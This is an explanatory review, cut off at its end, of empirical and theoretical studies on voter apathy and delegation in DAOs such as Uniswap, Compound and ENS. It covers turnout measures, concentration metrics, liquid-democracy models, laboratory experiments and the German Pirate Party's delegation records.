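# Voter Apathy and Delegation in DAOs: What the Empirical Studies Show

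## How DAOs vote and how turnout and concentration are measured

A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) makes decisions by member vote. Software on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, records the votes and often carries out the decisions. This software consists of smart contracts, programs that run as written once someone triggers them. DAOs typically issue tradable governance tokens. Each token usually carries one vote, so someone with a thousand tokens has a thousand votes, much as shareholders have votes in proportion to their shares.

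The first DAO, called The DAO, appeared on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016 and lost its deposits to a hack before it began operating. MakerDAO, which issues a digital currency, introduced voting on the blockchain in 2018. Compound, a lending service, followed in 2020. Many other projects adapted its design, including Uniswap, an exchange where people trade tokens without a broker. *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that DAOs managed about $12 billion in early 2023.

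Members vote on proposals, which mostly change the software, adjust a service's economic settings or move money, according to *The Governance of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2023). A Compound proposal, for example, may set the interest rate model for a loan market or open a new market. Proposals can also make grants. In July 2021, Uniswap's voters gave $20 million from the treasury, the DAO's common fund, to a new lobbying group called the DeFi Education Fund. *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (Fritsch, Müller and Wattenhofer, 2022) describes this decision as somewhat controversial.

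### One proposal from forum post to execution

Uniswap's biggest recent decision shows the whole voting procedure. In November 2025, Uniswap founder Hayden Adams and Uniswap Foundation board members Ken Ng and Devin Walsh posted *UNIfication Proposal* (2025) on the DAO's forum. They wanted the exchange to keep part of the trading fees, which until then had gone entirely to the people who supply it with tokens to trade, and use that money to burn, or permanently destroy, UNI, Uniswap's governance token. They also proposed burning 100 million UNI from the treasury at once and spending 20 million UNI a year on development.

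Uniswap's *Governance Process*, last updated in April 2026, requires at least seven days of forum discussion. Most replies to this plan were positive, though one reader thought the post sounded more like an announcement than an invitation to talk.

The next step is a "temperature check", a five-day poll on a website called Snapshot, in which a proposal needs 10 million UNI in favor. Snapshot is off-chain, meaning that the votes are not recorded on the blockchain. According to *Snapshot polls*, a guide from Tally, the company behind a widely used voting site, Snapshot weights votes by each address's token balance at one fixed moment, so voters can't use tokens they acquire afterward in that poll. Voters sign a message with the key to their address and pay no transaction fee, but no smart contract acts on the result. *Blockchain Governance* (2024) points out that Snapshot could also censor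 voters, because the individual votes are not on the blockchain.

The last step is a binding on-chain vote. An address with at least 1 million UNI of voting power submits the proposal as executable code. Voting opens two days later and lasts seven days, and the proposal needs 40 million UNI in favor. If it passes, a contract called a timelock delays execution for two days so that people can see the changes before they take effect.

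The package in the UNIfication vote contained eight function calls, which Adams, Ng and Walsh listed on the voting page. One burned the 100 million UNI, others redirected the fees, and another signed a services agreement with Uniswap Labs, the company that develops the exchange. A committee had negotiated that agreement after the Snapshot poll, and the final terms deviated from the draft in the original post, so voters in the poll and voters on the blockchain approved slightly different texts. A reviewer on the *UNIfication Proposal* thread simulated the code and noted that Labs could claim 5 million UNI on January 1, 2026. L2BEAT, a research group that votes in Uniswap's governance, checked the function calls against the published specification before voting in favor.

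Voting ran from December 19 to December 25, 2025, and Adams urged delegates to vote before the holiday, as The Block's *'Vote before Christmas or end up on Santa's naughty list'* (2025) reported. ForkLog quoted Adams's final count of 125,342,017 votes for and 742 against. The code ran after the timelock.

On-chain voting costs transaction fees, and *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) reports that most DAOs now vote off-chain and rely on trusted members to carry out the result. Yearn Finance and SushiSwap, for instance, have relied on community-elected signers who must jointly approve each transaction. A study that uses only blockchain data therefore misses most DAOs, and for a DAO like Uniswap it covers only the final stage, after weak proposals have dropped out.

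Quorum, the minimum number of votes a proposal needs to be valid, also varies. Uniswap requires 40 million votes, 4% of its original supply of 1 billion UNI. Compound requires 400,000, also 4% of its supply of 10 million. In both systems only votes in favor count toward quorum, so opponents cannot help a proposal pass by voting against it, as they can where all votes count. *Blockchain Governance* lists a quorum of 5% at Lido, and both 2% and 20% at Aave, which has different thresholds.

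Abstentions count as turnout, so voter apathy refers only to people who cast no vote at all. Compound's software, for example, accepts three choices, "for", "against" and "abstain". In May 2026 Koen proposed, in *Return 12.5M Delegated Tokens to the Governance Timelock* (2026), that Uniswap's voters take back voting power that the treasury had given to delegates. In the Snapshot poll, voters cast 10.96 million UNI for the proposal, about 229 UNI against and 7.28 million UNI as "abstain", and all of these votes count as turnout.

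### Tokens cannot vote until someone delegates them

In Compound and the many systems that copied it, a token's votes cannot be used until its owner sends a transaction assigning them to an address, as Tally's *Compound Governor* explains. That address, called the delegate, can belong to someone else or to the owner, which is self-delegation. The owner keeps the tokens and can still sell them. In Compound, each address can delegate only its whole balance, and only to one address at a time. The delegate's votes rise and fall automatically as the owner buys or sells tokens.

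The software counts the votes that each delegate holds when voting opens and ignores later changes. *Do we need to delegate votes before a proposal is active?*, a thread on the forum of OpenZeppelin, a maker of smart-contract software, explains that without this rule, Alice could vote with ten tokens and then pass them to Bob, who could vote with them again. As a result, owners who have never delegated and learn of a proposal only after voting opens cannot vote on it. Owners who dislike how a delegate is voting can withdraw their votes only for later proposals.

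Feichtinger and colleagues found that at ENS, a DAO that runs a naming service for Ethereum addresses, on average almost 30% of the votes cast per day came from addresses with no voting power. They suspect that these users did not realize they had to delegate to themselves before voting.

Delegation in these systems also goes only one step. If Ana delegates to Ben, and Ben delegates to Cara, Cara can vote with Ben's own tokens, but Ana's votes stay with Ben. In many versions of liquid democracy, the system of revocable vote-lending from which DAOs borrowed the idea, Ana's votes would pass to Cara. In *Delegated voting in decentralized autonomous organizations*, a review of 13 publications, Weidener, Laredo and colleagues (2025) add that many DAOs use delegation in a more static way than liquid democracy theory describes.

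### Four turnout rates

Voting in a DAO takes two steps, delegating tokens and then casting votes, so turnout can be measured in more than one way. For example, a hypothetical DAO has 1,000,000 tokens and 10,000 holders. Holders have delegated 300,000 of the tokens to 200 delegates. On one proposal, 20 of those delegates, all of them also holders, cast a total of 120,000 votes.

| Turnout as a share of | Calculation | Result |
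|---|---|---|
| Holders | 20 ÷ 10,000 | 0.2% |
| Delegates | 20 ÷ 200 | 10% |
| Delegated tokens | 120,000 ÷ 300,000 | 40% |
| Total supply | 120,000 ÷ 1,000,000 | 12% |

All four of these figures are correct, but they could be used to describe the same vote as a failure or a fair success. Turnout as a share of total supply is the product of two of the other figures. Here, 30% of tokens were delegated and 40% of those were voted, which gives 12%. Turnout by this measure can therefore be low because owners don't delegate or because delegates don't vote, and the two problems have different remedies.

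Some studies use a fifth rate, indirect turnout. Feichtinger and colleagues, for example, count holders whose delegate voted as well as those who voted themselves. If the 20 active delegates in the invented DAO represented 1,500 holders, including themselves, indirect turnout would be 15%, compared with 0.2% for direct voting.

*Dhive Communication Thread* (dhive, 2025), a running log of Uniswap votes, records a March 2025 Snapshot poll in which 253 voters cast 60,612,053 votes, about 6% of the UNI supply. Feichtinger and colleagues counted 368,193 addresses holding UNI in January 2023. If that number was about the same in 2025, roughly 0.07% of holders voted.

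Delegation rates also depend on whether they are measured against all tokens or only those in circulation. Fritsch and colleagues noted that only about two thirds of all UNI and COMP, Compound's token, was in circulation in early 2022, with the rest due for release later. The 20% of Uniswap's total supply that was delegated was therefore 30% of the tokens that anyone could have delegated. The number of delegates also depends on how a DAO distributed its tokens. ENS and Gitcoin, a DAO that funds public goods, required people to name a delegate when they claimed their free starting tokens. Many of these delegates never voted, which lowers turnout among delegates in those two DAOs compared with Uniswap or Compound, where only people interested in voting had a reason to delegate.

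### Measuring concentration

Turnout leaves open how the votes divide among those who have them. Two numbers dominate the literature on that. The Gini coefficient, which the statistician Corrado Gini introduced in 1912 and which economists mostly apply to income and wealth, runs from 0, when everyone holds the same amount, to 1, when one party holds everything. One way to compute it is to take every pair of people, add up the gaps between their holdings, and divide by the number of people times the total:

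$$G = \frac{\sum_{i<j} |x_i - x_j|}{n \sum_i x_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the holding of person $i$ and $n$ is the number of people. Suppose five people hold 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 of a DAO's 100 tokens. The differences between the ten pairs of holdings add up to 180, so the Gini is 180 / (5 × 100) = 0.36. Feichtinger and colleagues put the Gini of wealth in most countries between 0.7 and 0.85.

The Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of parties that together hold more than half the voting power. In the example, the largest holder has 40 and the two largest have 70, so the coefficient is 2. A low coefficient means few parties need to agree to control the DAO.

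Suppose the two smallest holders now delegate to the largest, while the other three delegate to themselves. Voting power becomes 55, 30 and 15, and the Nakamoto coefficient drops to 1 because one person can decide every vote. Whether the Gini rises or falls depends on whether the sample includes people without voting power. The Gini falls to 0.27 among the three delegates but rises to 0.56 among all five people, two of whom have no votes.

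With $n$ people the Gini cannot exceed $1 - 1/n$, so a small DAO can never score close to 1. In Feichtinger and colleagues' data for January 2023, Strike had four delegates and a Gini of 0.667 among them, compared with 0.938 at ENS. Yet a single delegate held a majority of the delegated votes at Strike, while at ENS it took 19 delegates to reach a majority. The Nakamoto coefficient is therefore a better guide than the Gini to who can control a vote, but its threshold is half of all delegated votes, not half of the votes cast. In the invented DAO with 300,000 delegated tokens, the coefficient is the number of delegates needed to hold more than 150,000, but with 120,000 votes cast, just over 60,000 were enough to win.

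Both measures can be applied to the tokens people own and to the votes delegates can cast. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) reports the two separately, and also counts how many addresses it takes to reach a third of the total. Comparing ownership with voting power is the first step toward learning whether delegation itself concentrates power or passes on existing inequality.

### Addresses are not people

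All of these measures count addresses, the account numbers on the ledger. Anyone can read what each address holds and how it voted, but the ledger does not record who owns it. One person can control several addresses, and one address can hold tokens for several people.

A single address can represent many people or none. Exchanges typically keep their customers' tokens in a few addresses, which look like very large individual holders. Smart contracts also hold tokens. When Feichtinger and colleagues collected their data, one contract held about 61% of all ENS tokens under a time lock that would release them over several years, and nobody could vote with them. Counting that contract as a holder would have given ENS an ownership Nakamoto coefficient of 1. After the researchers removed contracts and exchange addresses, the coefficient was 94. *Fairness in Token Delegation*, using later data,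 reports that as few as one to eight addresses control between a third and half of the supply at ENS and Uniswap. The difference between the two studies probably has more to do with which addresses each team kept than with two years of trading.

One person can also control many addresses, which makes power look more widely spread than it is. The delegation rules encourage this because an address can delegate only its whole balance to one delegate. A large owner who wants to support several delegates must first split the tokens over several addresses, and Fritsch and colleagues mention that the venture capital firm a16z runs a program of this kind. They also traced token transfers between addresses and found groups of addresses that probably belong to one owner. A voter may also be an organization. *The On-Chain and Off-Chain Mechanisms of DAO-to-DAO Voting* (2026) describes DAOs that buy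 or earn the tokens of other DAOs and vote in them, so a single ballot in one DAO can be the result of a vote in another.

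## What models and laboratory experiments predict about abstaining and delegating

Only about 0.07% of UNI holders voted in the March 2025 Snapshot poll. One explanation is that most holders have too little at stake. Someone who cares only about money should vote when the expected gain is larger than the cost:

$$p \times B > C$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the vote is pivotal, meaning that it changes the result. $B$ is what the holder gains if the better option wins instead of the worse one. $C$ is the cost of voting, including any transaction fee and the time it takes to understand the proposal.

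Suppose a holder owns 100 tokens worth $5 each, or $500 in total, and a proposal would raise the token's price by 2%. The holder gains $10 if it passes. Suppose also that the margin among all other voters is equally likely to be anything from 10 million votes against to 10 million in favor. The holder's 100 votes change the result only if the proposal would otherwise lose by fewer than 100 votes, and the chance of that is 100 in 20 million, or 1 in 200,000. The expected gain from voting is therefore $10 ÷ 200,000, or $0.00005. If half an hour of reading and a transaction fee together cost the holder $10, voting costs 200,000 times the expected gain.

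A larger holder is more likely to decide the vote and has more to gain from it, so the expected gain from voting rises with the square of the holding. Someone with $5 million of the same token has a 5% chance of deciding the vote and would gain $100,000, so their expected gain is $5,000. With these invented numbers, the expected gain exceeds the cost of voting for holdings above about $224,000.

Real votes can have much wider margins than this. The proposal to take back Uniswap's delegated tokens passed its poll with about 960,000 votes to spare, so nobody with less UNI than that could have changed the result alone. Close results are also rare where everyone starts with one vote. In *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy*, Kling, Kunegis and colleagues (2015) found a single tie among 6,517 proposals in the online voting system of Germany's Pirate Party.

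In *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, Stanford law professor Jeff Strnad (2025) applies this reasoning to DAOs and adds that small holders have little reason even to become informed. The holder in the example gets the $10 whether or not they vote, so they are better off free riding on the work of others. If everyone does this, few voters know much about the proposals. Many token owners also spread their investments across many tokens and cannot follow the governance of more than a few. People often diversify so that they don't have to study individual projects.

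One delegation transaction can cover many proposals, but the expected gain for a small holder is still tiny. If the $500 holder's votes went to a good delegate on 50 such proposals a year, the expected gain would be a quarter of a cent, too little to justify the time needed to choose a delegate, let alone to check on one. A small holder who considered only money would therefore neither vote nor delegate. The formula leaves out interest in the project and a sense of duty, so a holder who has those motives may do either.

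### When fewer voters decide better

Low turnout doesn't necessarily lead to bad decisions. Most theorists assume that a proposal has a right answer, as when voters must judge whether a software change is safe, and that everyone wants to find it. They then work out how often the group does. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if each voter judges independently and is right more than half the time, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, five voters reach the right decision 68% of the time and 101 voters about 98% of the time.

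Delegation replaces many independent judgments with a few better ones. The table shows the effect on a hypothetical group of 101 voters when delegates are right 70% of the time.

| Each ordinary voter is right | All 101 vote | One delegate holds all votes | Five delegates share the votes equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% of the time | 16% | 70% | 84% |
| 52% of the time | 66% | 70% | 84% |
| 60% of the time | 98% | 70% | 84% |

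Delegation helps when ordinary voters choose correctly about half the time or less, and hurts when they are moderately well informed. In the last row, it would take about 25 delegates with equal votes to match the full group voting directly.

In 2018, the computer scientists Anson Kahng, Simon Mackenzie and Ariel Procaccia asked whether any way of delegating could bring the gains without risking the losses. *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues, 2025) describes their model in detail. Voters choose between a right and a wrong option, and each has a fixed probability of choosing correctly, called competence. A social network links the voters. Each voter either votes or delegates to a more competent neighbor, and delegated votes pass along the chain until they reach someone who votes.

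Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia studied whether a delegation rule could do better than direct voting in at least some cases ("positive gain") without ever doing noticeably worse in large groups ("do no harm"). They proved that no rule can meet both conditions if each voter decides by looking only at their own neighborhood. For any such rule that sometimes helps, there are networks in which a few people collect so many votes that their individual errors decide the outcome, even though every vote moves to a better-informed person.

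They also proved that a central authority can satisfy both requirements by limiting how many votes anyone can collect, provided the limit grows more slowly than the square root of the logarithm of the number of voters. For a million voters, that square root is about 3.7. The theorem doesn't set a particular limit, but it requires votes to be spread very thinly. A limit would also be hard to enforce. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (Gölz, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) cites the objection that people can always copy their favorite delegate's ballot by hand, which has the same effect as delegating and is harder to see. In a DAO, a delegate could also avoid the limit by opening a second address.

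Abstaining, like delegating, can leave a decision to better-informed people, but it raises the weight of everyone who votes rather than that of particular people. Strnad found that partial abstention, in which a holder votes with only some of their tokens, compares well with several forms of delegation in reaching correct decisions. This matters for large holders because they can outweigh what smaller voters know if they vote with all their tokens.

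These results depend on assumptions that DAOs often violate. Some proposals, such as Uniswap's $20 million grant to a lobbying group, have no right answer because members could want different things. However, Strnad suggests that for DAOs run for profit, the right decision is the one that maximizes the token's price. Voters who read the same forum posts also don't judge independently, so a large group of them may know little more than a small one.

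### How popular delegates attract more votes

Gölz and colleagues modeled how delegated votes accumulate. Members join one at a time, and each new member either votes personally or, with a fixed probability, delegates to an existing member chosen at random. If that member has also delegated, the votes pass on to the next delegate, as in liquid democracy.

Suppose a group has five members. Three have delegated to Ana, so she has four votes, and Ben has only his own. A newcomer who delegates to a random member has a 4 in 5 chance of adding to Ana's total, because a vote given to any of her three delegators also passes to her. If it does, Ana has five of the six votes, and the next delegated vote has a 5 in 6 chance of reaching her. Her lead is likely to grow even though newcomers choose at random, without regard to her popularity.

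The model gives the expected total of the very first member exactly. If $d$ is the probability that a newcomer delegates and $S_t$ is the first member's total when the group has $t$ members, then

$$E[S_{t+1}] = \left(1 + \frac{d}{t}\right) E[S_t], \qquad S_1 = 1$$

With $d = 0.5$ the expected total is 1, then 1.5, then 1.875, and in the long run it grows in proportion to $t^d$.

| Members | First member's expected votes if half of newcomers delegate | First member's expected votes if 80% delegate |
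|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 (35%) | 6.7 (67%) |
| 100 | 11.3 (11%) | 42.7 (43%) |
| 1,000 | 35.7 (3.6%) | 270 (27%) |
| 10,000 | 113 (1.1%) | 1,702 (17%) |

The first member's vote total keeps rising as the group grows, but their share of all votes falls. It falls slowly when most people delegate. In a group of 1,000 where 80% of newcomers delegate, the first member can still expect more than a quarter of all votes.

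In most DAOs delegation goes only one step, so a vote given to one of Ana's delegators would stop there. But the same odds would arise if newcomers chose delegates in proportion to the votes each delegate already had, for example because a website listed the biggest delegates first. Gölz and colleagues also simulated newcomers who strongly prefer popular members. When the chance of choosing a member rose with the square of one plus the number of delegations that member had received, nearly all delegated votes went to one person.

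Their remedy is to let each person name two acceptable delegates and have the software give the vote to whichever has fewer votes. In the example, the newcomer's vote now reaches Ana only if both choices lead to her. The chance of that is 4/5 × 4/5, or 64%, so Ben's chance rises from 20% to 36%. When newcomers choose at random, the largest total grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the group's size, so it barely increases between 10,000 members and a million. With a single choice and half of newcomers delegating, the first member's expected total would grow tenfold over the same range.

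In simulations with up to 5,000 members, letting members name two delegates had a clear benefit even in small groups. Most of the benefit remained when newcomers chose delegates in proportion to their popularity, but it disappeared when newcomers favored popular delegates more strongly, because their two choices were then usually the same person. Naming a third delegate added little. Assigning votes at random between the two choices also helped little, so the benefit comes from sending each vote to the delegate with fewer votes.

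Gölz and colleagues had no real delegation data to test this on, because the Pirate Party's privacy officer could not share its records. The method also needs software that lets a voter name two delegates, and Compound's allows only one. *Liquid Democracy with Ranked Delegations* (2021) studies a related design in which people rank several delegates, so that fewer votes are lost when a delegate abstains or when people delegate in a circle.

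### When concentration stays harmless

Procaccia later joined Halpern, Halpern and colleagues (2021) in defending liquid democracy against his earlier result. Their *In Defense of Fluid Democracy*, an early version of the paper by Berinsky and colleagues, argues that the impossibility proof relies on unusual networks that real voters would rarely form. They drop the network so that anyone can delegate to anyone, and study what happens with high probability instead of in the worst case.

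They show that delegation does no harm in large groups if two conditions hold. The largest number of votes held by one person must grow more slowly than the group, and delegation must raise the average competence behind each vote by at least some fixed amount. They then prove that three patterns of behavior meet both conditions, whatever the distribution of competence, as long as it is continuous:

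- **Upward delegation.** Everyone has the same chance of delegating, and those who do choose at random among more competent people.
- **Confidence-based delegation.** Less competent people are more likely to delegate, but they choose their delegate completely at random. This works because those who keep their votes are better informed on average.
- **General continuous delegation.** Everyone has the same chance of delegating, and more competent people are more likely to receive votes, although some votes go to less competent ones.

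Upward delegation is mathematically the same process as the single-choice model of Gölz and colleagues, with members joining in order of competence. Votes therefore accumulate the same way in both papers, but their conclusions about whether this matters differ. As the group grows, the largest number of votes held by one person grows without limit, which worries Gölz and colleagues. But it shrinks as a share of the group, which is enough for the theorem, whose guarantee applies only to sufficiently large groups. The table above shows how much one person can hold in a group of a hundred or a thousand.

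The three patterns also leave out the effect of fame, because a person's chance of being chosen depends on competence and never on the number of votes they already have. The guarantee doesn't apply if people choose delegates from a ranking by voting power.

Berinsky and colleagues tested these assumptions in 2022 with 168 people in six groups of 14 to 50, mostly in classrooms and company workshops where participants already knew one another. Each task had eight questions on one topic, such as naming the country of a famous building or predicting soccer results. Before seeing the questions, participants chose whether to answer the task themselves or delegate all of it to a named colleague. They later answered the tasks they had delegated, so the researchers could compare delegating with answering directly for the same people. The researchers did not pay participants for correct answers.

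Participants delegated in 505 of 1,096 cases (46%), with rates ranging from 22% to 80% by topic. Less competent people delegated more often, though the correlation was weak (-0.17), and delegated votes tended to go to more competent people. These findings fit the confidence-based and general patterns. They contradict upward delegation, because people also delegated to those who knew less than they did.

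Extreme concentration was rare. About 5% of those who voted directly received five or more delegations, and the researchers saw power concentrate in only one of 32 cases, although in one experiment more than half of the votes went to a single participant. The evidence that delegation improved the answers is weaker. Berinsky and colleagues conclude that liquid democracy was more likely to find the truth overall, but Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?*, point out that liquid democracy's share of correct answers was not significantly higher than direct voting's. Revel, Halpern, Berinsky and Jadbabaie published initial results in 2022 as *Liquid Democracy in Practice*.

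### Laboratory voters delegate too much

Mooers and colleagues tested whether people delegate the right amount when they know who the experts are. They proved that in any finite group with known experts and at least two other voters, some delegation does better than having everyone vote, if the least informed voters are close to guessing. But the best amount is small. In their main example, experts receive correct information 70% of the time and everyone else between 50% and 70%.

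| Group and rule | Share of non-experts who should delegate or abstain | Chance of a correct decision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 members, 1 expert: everyone votes | 0% | 71.7% |
| 5 members, 1 expert: delegation | 21.5% | 73.1% |
| 5 members, 1 expert: abstention | 40% | 72.4% |
| 5 members, 1 expert: everyone delegates | 100% | 70.0% |
| 15 members, 3 experts: everyone votes | 0% | 83.2% |
| 15 members, 3 experts: delegation | 16% | 84.3% |
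| 15 members, 3 experts: abstention | 40% | 84.9% |

In the group of five, a person whose information is right 55% of the time should vote rather than delegate to an expert who is right 70% of the time. The expert would be the better choice if only the two of them were involved, but the others may also delegate, and each extra vote the expert receives makes the group more vulnerable to one person's error. Even perfect behavior improves on universal voting by only about one or two percentage points, so a modest amount of excess delegation is enough to erase the gain.

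The researchers ran the experiment over Zoom with 300 people, mostly students at Columbia University and Barnard College. The computer hid a prize in a green or a purple box and sent each participant a hint, along with the probability that the hint was correct. Experts had to vote. Non-experts could vote or delegate to a randomly assigned expert in some sessions, and vote or abstain in the others. Each person played 40 rounds, with new groups and new experts each time, and earned $25.50 on average.

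Participants sensibly delegated less when their own hints were better. But they delegated 2 to 3.5 times as often as they should have in theory, though they abstained about as often as they should have. The excess delegation was largest among well-informed participants. In groups of five, participants with hints at least 65% reliable delegated 37% of the time and abstained 9% of the time.

In three of four comparisons, groups with delegation did worse than groups where everyone voted, but the differences were small and not statistically significant. The rules usually produce the same decision, so few cases distinguish them. The researchers therefore simulated 100,000 repetitions of each experiment by repeatedly drawing participants from their data, and looked only at decisions where the rules disagreed. Universal voting beat delegation in 70% of repetitions with groups of five and 67% with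 groups of fifteen. It beat abstention in only 44% and 31%, respectively. The simulations suggest that universal voting does better than delegation, but they are not conclusive.

In a second experiment, 550 people recruited online watched 300 moving dots for one second and judged whether some of them were drifting left or right. Nobody knew their own accuracy or the experts'. Experts were the top fifth of performers in recent rounds, and groups had 5, 15 or 125 members. Participants again delegated far more often than others abstained, and more than twice as often in the groups of five. Universal voting beat delegation in 87%, 97% and 95% of the simulated repetitions for groups of 5, 15 and 125. In the groups of 125, universal voting and abstention did about equally well.

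The dot experiment also suggests that one reason people delegate too much is that they overestimate experts. In the smaller groups, participants estimated their own accuracy well, at 58% on average against a true 59%, but they thought experts were right 71% of the time when the real figure was 63%. These beliefs don't explain why participants delegated more often than they abstained, because that difference remained when the researchers took beliefs into account. Mooers and colleagues conjecture that people deciding whether to delegate compare themselves with the expert and forget that others are delegating too, whereas the option to abstain makes people think about who will vote.

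The two research groups reached different conclusions partly because they studied different situations. In the experiments of Berinsky and colleagues, people could delegate to any colleague, and the votes spread out. In those of Mooers and colleagues, all delegated votes went to the one-fifth of members the researchers had labeled experts. A DAO where most delegated tokens go to a short list of well-known delegates is closer to the second situation. But DAO members start with unequal votes, unlike the participants in either group's experiments, and these delegates may not be better informed than other members.

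### The German Pirate Party's most powerful delegates

The Pirate Party offers a test outside the laboratory. Its members used LiquidFeedback, software for liquid democracy, to vote on proposals for the party's program. Each member started with one vote, so any inequality in voting power came from delegation. In a DAO, delegation adds to existing inequality among token owners.

Kling and colleagues analyzed all records from August 2010 to November 2013, which covered 13,836 users, 499,009 votes and 14,964 delegations. Members could delegate on everything, on one subject area or on a single issue, and could withdraw their votes at any time. Most voters held no delegated votes, and only 38 ever held more than 100 delegations. One of the most powerful was a linguistics professor whose vote, according to *Der Spiegel*, "was like a decree".

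Delegations became more concentrated over time, as models of popularity would predict. The Gini coefficient of received delegations rose, and fewer people delegated to each other. Ordinary members increasingly delegated their votes to a few people whom Kling and colleagues call super-voters. Gölz and colleagues designed their model partly to reproduce the pattern that Kling and colleagues had found, so the agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

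Delegates were much more active than ordinary users. The median user who received delegations voted on 64 issues, compared with 42 for users who delegated at least once and 8 for all users. Users didn't mainly choose delegates who shared their opinions. Before delegating, they had voted the same way as their chosen delegates 61% of the time, only somewhat more often than two random voters did (51%).

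Kling and colleagues then recounted without the delegated votes, and the result stayed the same in 84.9% of cases. The recount assumes that members who delegated would otherwise not have voted, which is uncertain because many of them were active users. Powerful delegates reversed the result in only about a third of the votes they could have decided, and they agreed with the majority more often than ordinary members did.

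Delegates also kept proposals passing. Members became more critical as they gained experience, and their approval rate fell from about 80% to below 50%, while proposals typically needed two-thirds support. When Kling and colleagues included the votes that delegates cast for others, approval stayed at about 70%. They suggest that delegates with many votes felt social pressure not to block proposals because their votes were public.

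The members were less comfortable with this arrangement. After a party congress in 2011, they began to argue about whether a system with super-voters was democratic, and many users became inactive. It is unclear from the records how much the super-voters contributed to the drop in activity, because activity also rose and fell with elections and party congresses.

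## Voting records: who votes and how often

Voting records support the prediction that few small holders vote. Feichtinger and colleagues collected every vote, delegation and token transfer in 21 Ethereum DAOs, from each DAO's launch until January 31, 2023. For Compound, Uniswap, ENS and Gitcoin, they measured turnout on each proposal as a share of holders, of delegates and of delegated tokens. Only a tiny share of holders voted in all four DAOs, and turnout was usually highest as a share of delegated tokens.

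They also calculated average turnout among delegated tokens for every DAO except Euler, which had not yet held an on-chain vote. The table shows nine of the 20 DAOs.

| DAO | Delegates in January 2023 | Proposals | Average share of delegated tokens voted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fei | 347 | 86 | 11.2% |
| PoolTogether | 466 | 60 | 17.6% |
| Uniswap | 27,805 | 39 | 20.9% |
| Gitcoin | 6,341 | 45 | 28.6% |
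| Compound | 4,807 | 147 | 32.2% |
| ENS | 11,834 | 12 | 39.2% |
| Radicle | 75 | 11 | 58.9% |
| Strike | 4 | 29 | 62.2% |
| Ampleforth | 255 | 13 | 77.4% |

The mean of the 20 DAOs' average turnouts is about 41%. Silo and Braintrust have the same turnout and the same costs to the dollar in the published table, so one row is probably a copying error. Leaving either out barely changes the mean.

Turnout can also be high when hardly anyone takes part. At Strike, a lending service, one account wrote every proposal and cast all the votes on all but the first few. It always voted with 131,000 tokens, just above the quorum of 130,000. At ENS, by contrast, about 60% of holders on average voted or had a delegate who voted. ENS required people to name a delegate to claim their free tokens, which probably helped.

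### Few holders vote even when voting is free

Those 21 DAOs vote on the blockchain, where each vote costs a fee. Voting on Snapshot is free, but most holders don't vote there either. For *A Network Analysis of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, Ziegler, Praski and colleagues (2024) at the Technical University of Munich collected data on 31,002 DAOs that use Snapshot, with 220,960 proposals and about 52 million votes. They wanted to know whether DAOs follow the "90-9-1 rule" of online communities, a rule of thumb that 90% of members only read, 9% contribute now and then, and 1% produce most of the content. In a DAO, the three groups would be holders who do nothing, holders who vote and holders who write proposals.

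Ziegler and colleagues found a split of roughly 95-5-1 between passive holders, voters and proposal writers, with 5.33% of holders voting. (The figures add up to 101 because proposal writers also count as voters.) DAO members are therefore more passive than the 90-9-1 rule predicts, although the researchers treat the result as confirming it. Other communities also differ from the rule. The researchers cite one study that found 75% of users on Twitter, now X, were silent observers, and another that found a 75-24-1 split in online health networks.

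The 5.33% figure may overstate the share of holders who have ever voted, because the formula in the paper adds up the voters on every proposal and divides the total by the number of different holders. Suppose a DAO has 1,000 holders, and the same ten people vote on each of 20 proposals. The formula gives 200 ÷ 1,000, or 20%, although only 1% of holders ever voted. If the researchers followed the formula, fewer than 5.33% of holders have probably ever voted. If they counted each voter once, 5.33% voted at least once, and fewer voted on a typical proposal. The figure also excludes DAOs that vote with unique tokens or a list of approved members, because the researchers lacked complete holder data for them.

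### Fourteen DAOs where most locked tokens vote

Okutan, Schmid and Pignolet (2025), in *Democracy for DAOs*, found much higher turnout on the Internet Computer, a blockchain that offers its DAOs a shared governance system. They studied 14 of its 29 DAOs, each at least six months old, and more than 3,000 proposals up to September 30, 2024. On average, 64.34% of the voting power took part in each vote, ranging from about 54% at Kinic, an AI project, to about 80% at Nuance, a publishing site.

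These DAOs differ from Uniswap and Compound in several ways. Holders must lock their tokens for a period before they can vote, and longer periods give them more votes. Most of the DAOs reward voters with tokens. Voting is free because the application's developers pay the computing costs in advance. Holders can also set their locked tokens to follow other voters, separately for each type of proposal. The software votes automatically once a majority of the chosen voters agree. If a holder follows three people and one doesn't vote, the holder's tokens are still voted as long as the other two agree. In Compound, a holder's tokens go unused if their one delegate doesn't vote.

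Following probably accounts for much of the high turnout. Okutan and colleagues report that turnout was typically lower on critical proposals, such as payments from the treasury, and suggest that this is because following takes more effort to set up for them. However, in the same passage they also describe turnout as lowest on "harmless" proposals, such as requests for opinions, so the ranking is unclear. A proposal passes at once if more than half of all voting power supports it, and the average proposal passed in 1.14 days, although the standard voting period is at least four days. Many of these votes may therefore come from holders who chose whom to follow months earlier and never read the proposal. The researchers did not report how many votes were automatic.

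The 64% is a share of locked tokens, so it leaves out everyone who never locked any. If half of a DAO's tokens were locked, the same turnout would be 32% of total supply. The fairest comparison is with turnout among delegated tokens on Ethereum, which also leaves out holders who never delegated. Okutan and colleagues compare their DAOs with Compound, Uniswap, ENS and Gitcoin, for which they give rates between about 29% and 39%. But these are among the largest DAOs on Ethereum, while eight of the 14 Internet Computer DAOs had about 5,000 voting accounts or fewer. Across all 20 DAOs that Feichtinger and colleagues measured, turnout averaged 41%, and in a few small ones it was as high as on the Internet Computer.

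A gap of more than 20 percentage points remains, but the study can't show which feature causes it, because all 14 DAOs share the same system. One of the three researchers works at DFINITY, the foundation behind the Internet Computer.

### Why published averages disagree

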